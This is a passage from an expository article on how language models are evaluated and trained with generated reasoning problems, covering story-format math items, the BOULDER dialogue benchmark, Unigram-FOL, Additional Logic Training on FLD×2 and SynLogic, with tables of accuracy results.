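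Some of the formulation errors may come from flaws in the stories, even though three experts reviewed every problem. One story says that the time a gear takes to rotate is adjustable but "must not exceed six rotations per minute". Cao and colleagues count it as a mistake that DeepSeek R1 didn't conclude that a rotation takes at least 10 seconds. But the sentence compares a time with a speed, and a careful reader could be unsure which limit it sets. In another printed example, the original problem allows whole numbers up to and including 729, but the version with hidden conditions requires drones' step counts to "remain below" the limit, which, read strictly, excludes 729 and changes the answer.

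Models may also have seen the original problems in training, which would exaggerate the drop. Unfamiliarity with the story format contributes to the drop too. After training on ordinary problems, a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters scored 11 points lower on the AIME 2024 stories than on the originals. After training on both ordinary problems and stories, the gap was 4 points.

The stories are not much closer to real use than the originals. In the drone example, the reader has to add the cubes of three step counts and check whether the total is a multiple of a power of three, which no drone operator needs to do.

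### The same question inside a conversation

*Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2026) uses questions that a traveller might ask, such as the total price of several train tickets or the shortest walk between some sights. Its benchmark, BOULDER, presents each of 800 problems in two main ways: alone, with the data needed to solve it, and as the last question in a conversation with a travel assistant that has already looked up the same data.

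Seven of the eight models scored between about 0.87 and 0.97 out of 1 when the problem stood alone. Scores were substantially lower in conversation. Smaller models generally lost more, but the drop was significant even for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one example, a traveller wanted to arrive before sunset. The assistant said the sun would set at 9:20 p.m. but recommended a train arriving at 9:27.

The researchers then changed one feature at a time. Merging the traveller's messages into a single request raised the scores, and spreading an isolated problem over several messages lowered them. Removing the assistant's search tools often helped, but telling a model to act as a travel assistant lowered scores for about half the models. In conversation, the models wrote shorter replies and often gave an answer before working it out. Telling them to take more time when a question needed reasoning helped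 some of them, but a large gap remained.

This pattern suggests that the models could solve the problems but did less of the necessary reasoning in conversation. Kartáč and colleagues left out models that reason at length before replying as too slow and expensive for live conversation. Performance might drop much less in such models.

BOULDER is itself a templated test, in which a program fills slots in conversations that a language model has paraphrased for variety. Templates can therefore reproduce some important features of real use, such as earlier messages in a conversation. De Vries and colleagues cite a study of conversations with a database in which 36% of the questions depended on their context.

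### Does training on templates help with human-written problems?

If training on generated problems makes a model better at problems written by people, the two kinds must have something in common. Sileo tested for this improvement by training small language models on Unigram-FOL and on three older generated datasets. The table gives accuracy on FOLIO's validation set before and after further training on FOLIO. The smaller model has 184 million parameters.

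| Generated training data | Smaller model, before | Smaller model, after | Larger model, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 74.3 | 70.0 |
| RuleTaker | 55.1 | 71.3 | 77.2 |
| LogicNLI | 50.5 | 69.3 | 73.3 |
| FLD | 59.9 | 72.3 | 78.2 |
| Unigram-FOL | 64.4 | 78.2 | 82.2 |

Unigram-FOL raised the smaller model's accuracy by 15 points without any FOLIO training. The older datasets helped less, and once the smaller model had trained on FOLIO, it scored slightly lower with them than with no generated data. The larger model benefited from all four datasets.

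Sileo credits part of the improvement to more realistic English. Unigram-FOL uses everyday predicates and never puts an "if" inside a negation or another "if", where the material conditional can be counter-intuitive. But the smaller model scored only two points lower on FOLIO without the everyday predicates (about four questions) and one point lower without the restriction on "if" (about two questions). After FOLIO training, it did better without the restriction on "if" (81.2% versus 78.2%).

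The best result, 88.6%, came from training the larger model on Unigram-FOL, FLD and FOLIO. If the 17 labels were wrong in Sileo's copy too, a perfect reasoner would score 91.6%. To come that close, the model must have got nearly everything else right or reproduced some of the wrong labels, which it could have learned to do from similar errors in FOLIO's training set.

Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, tried the same idea on much larger models. Using a method they call Additional Logic Training, they trained Llama 3.1 70B on 100,000 problems from FLD×2, many of them about imaginary facts. They left the generated training datasets out of their evaluation because models tend to learn the superficial cues in them. The table gives accuracy on some of the other logic tests.

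| Test | Source | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustLR | Generated | 49.6 | 81.6 |
| LogicNLI | Generated | 34.9 | 50.9 |
| AbductionRules | Generated | 84.0 | 95.7 |
| FOLIO | Written by people | 58.9 | 66.7 |
| LogiQA | Exam questions | 64.3 | 69.4 |
| AR-LSAT | Exam questions | 21.5 | 25.0 |
| ReClor | Exam questions | 33.7 | 36.3 |

The model gained 12 to 32 points on these generated tests but only 3 to 8 on those written by people. On nine tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense, it gained an average of 0.8 points. Anyone who looked only at the generated tests would have greatly overestimated the improvement. The exception is bAbI's deduction task, a generated test on which the model did not improve.

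It is less clear what the model learned, because most of its gain required neither long proofs nor varied language. Morishita and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on simplified versions of FLD×2. Training on the full dataset raised its average on the logic tests from 42.8% to 52.2%. The average still reached 51.5% with only one-step problems, 52.2% with a single English pattern for each formula, and 49.9% without distractors.

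Some of the improvement on FOLIO may come from learning the strict convention that a conclusion is neutral unless the premises prove or disprove it. In one printed example, the trained model correctly answered "neutral" where the original model had accepted a conclusion that didn't follow. A model could learn this convention without getting any better at following a long argument.

Training on generated puzzles can also weaken the link between scores on such puzzles and performance on other problems. *SynLogic* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on many types of generated puzzles, such as Sudoku and ciphers. On new puzzles of the same types, it scored 52.9%, compared with 33.0% for a model of the same size trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning. Puzzle training also raised its score on AIME 2024 from 4.5% to 19.6%, but the other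 model scored 72.6%, so the puzzle scores were a very poor guide to which model was better at mathematics. On three other collections of reasoning tasks, the puzzle-trained model was ahead once and slightly behind twice.
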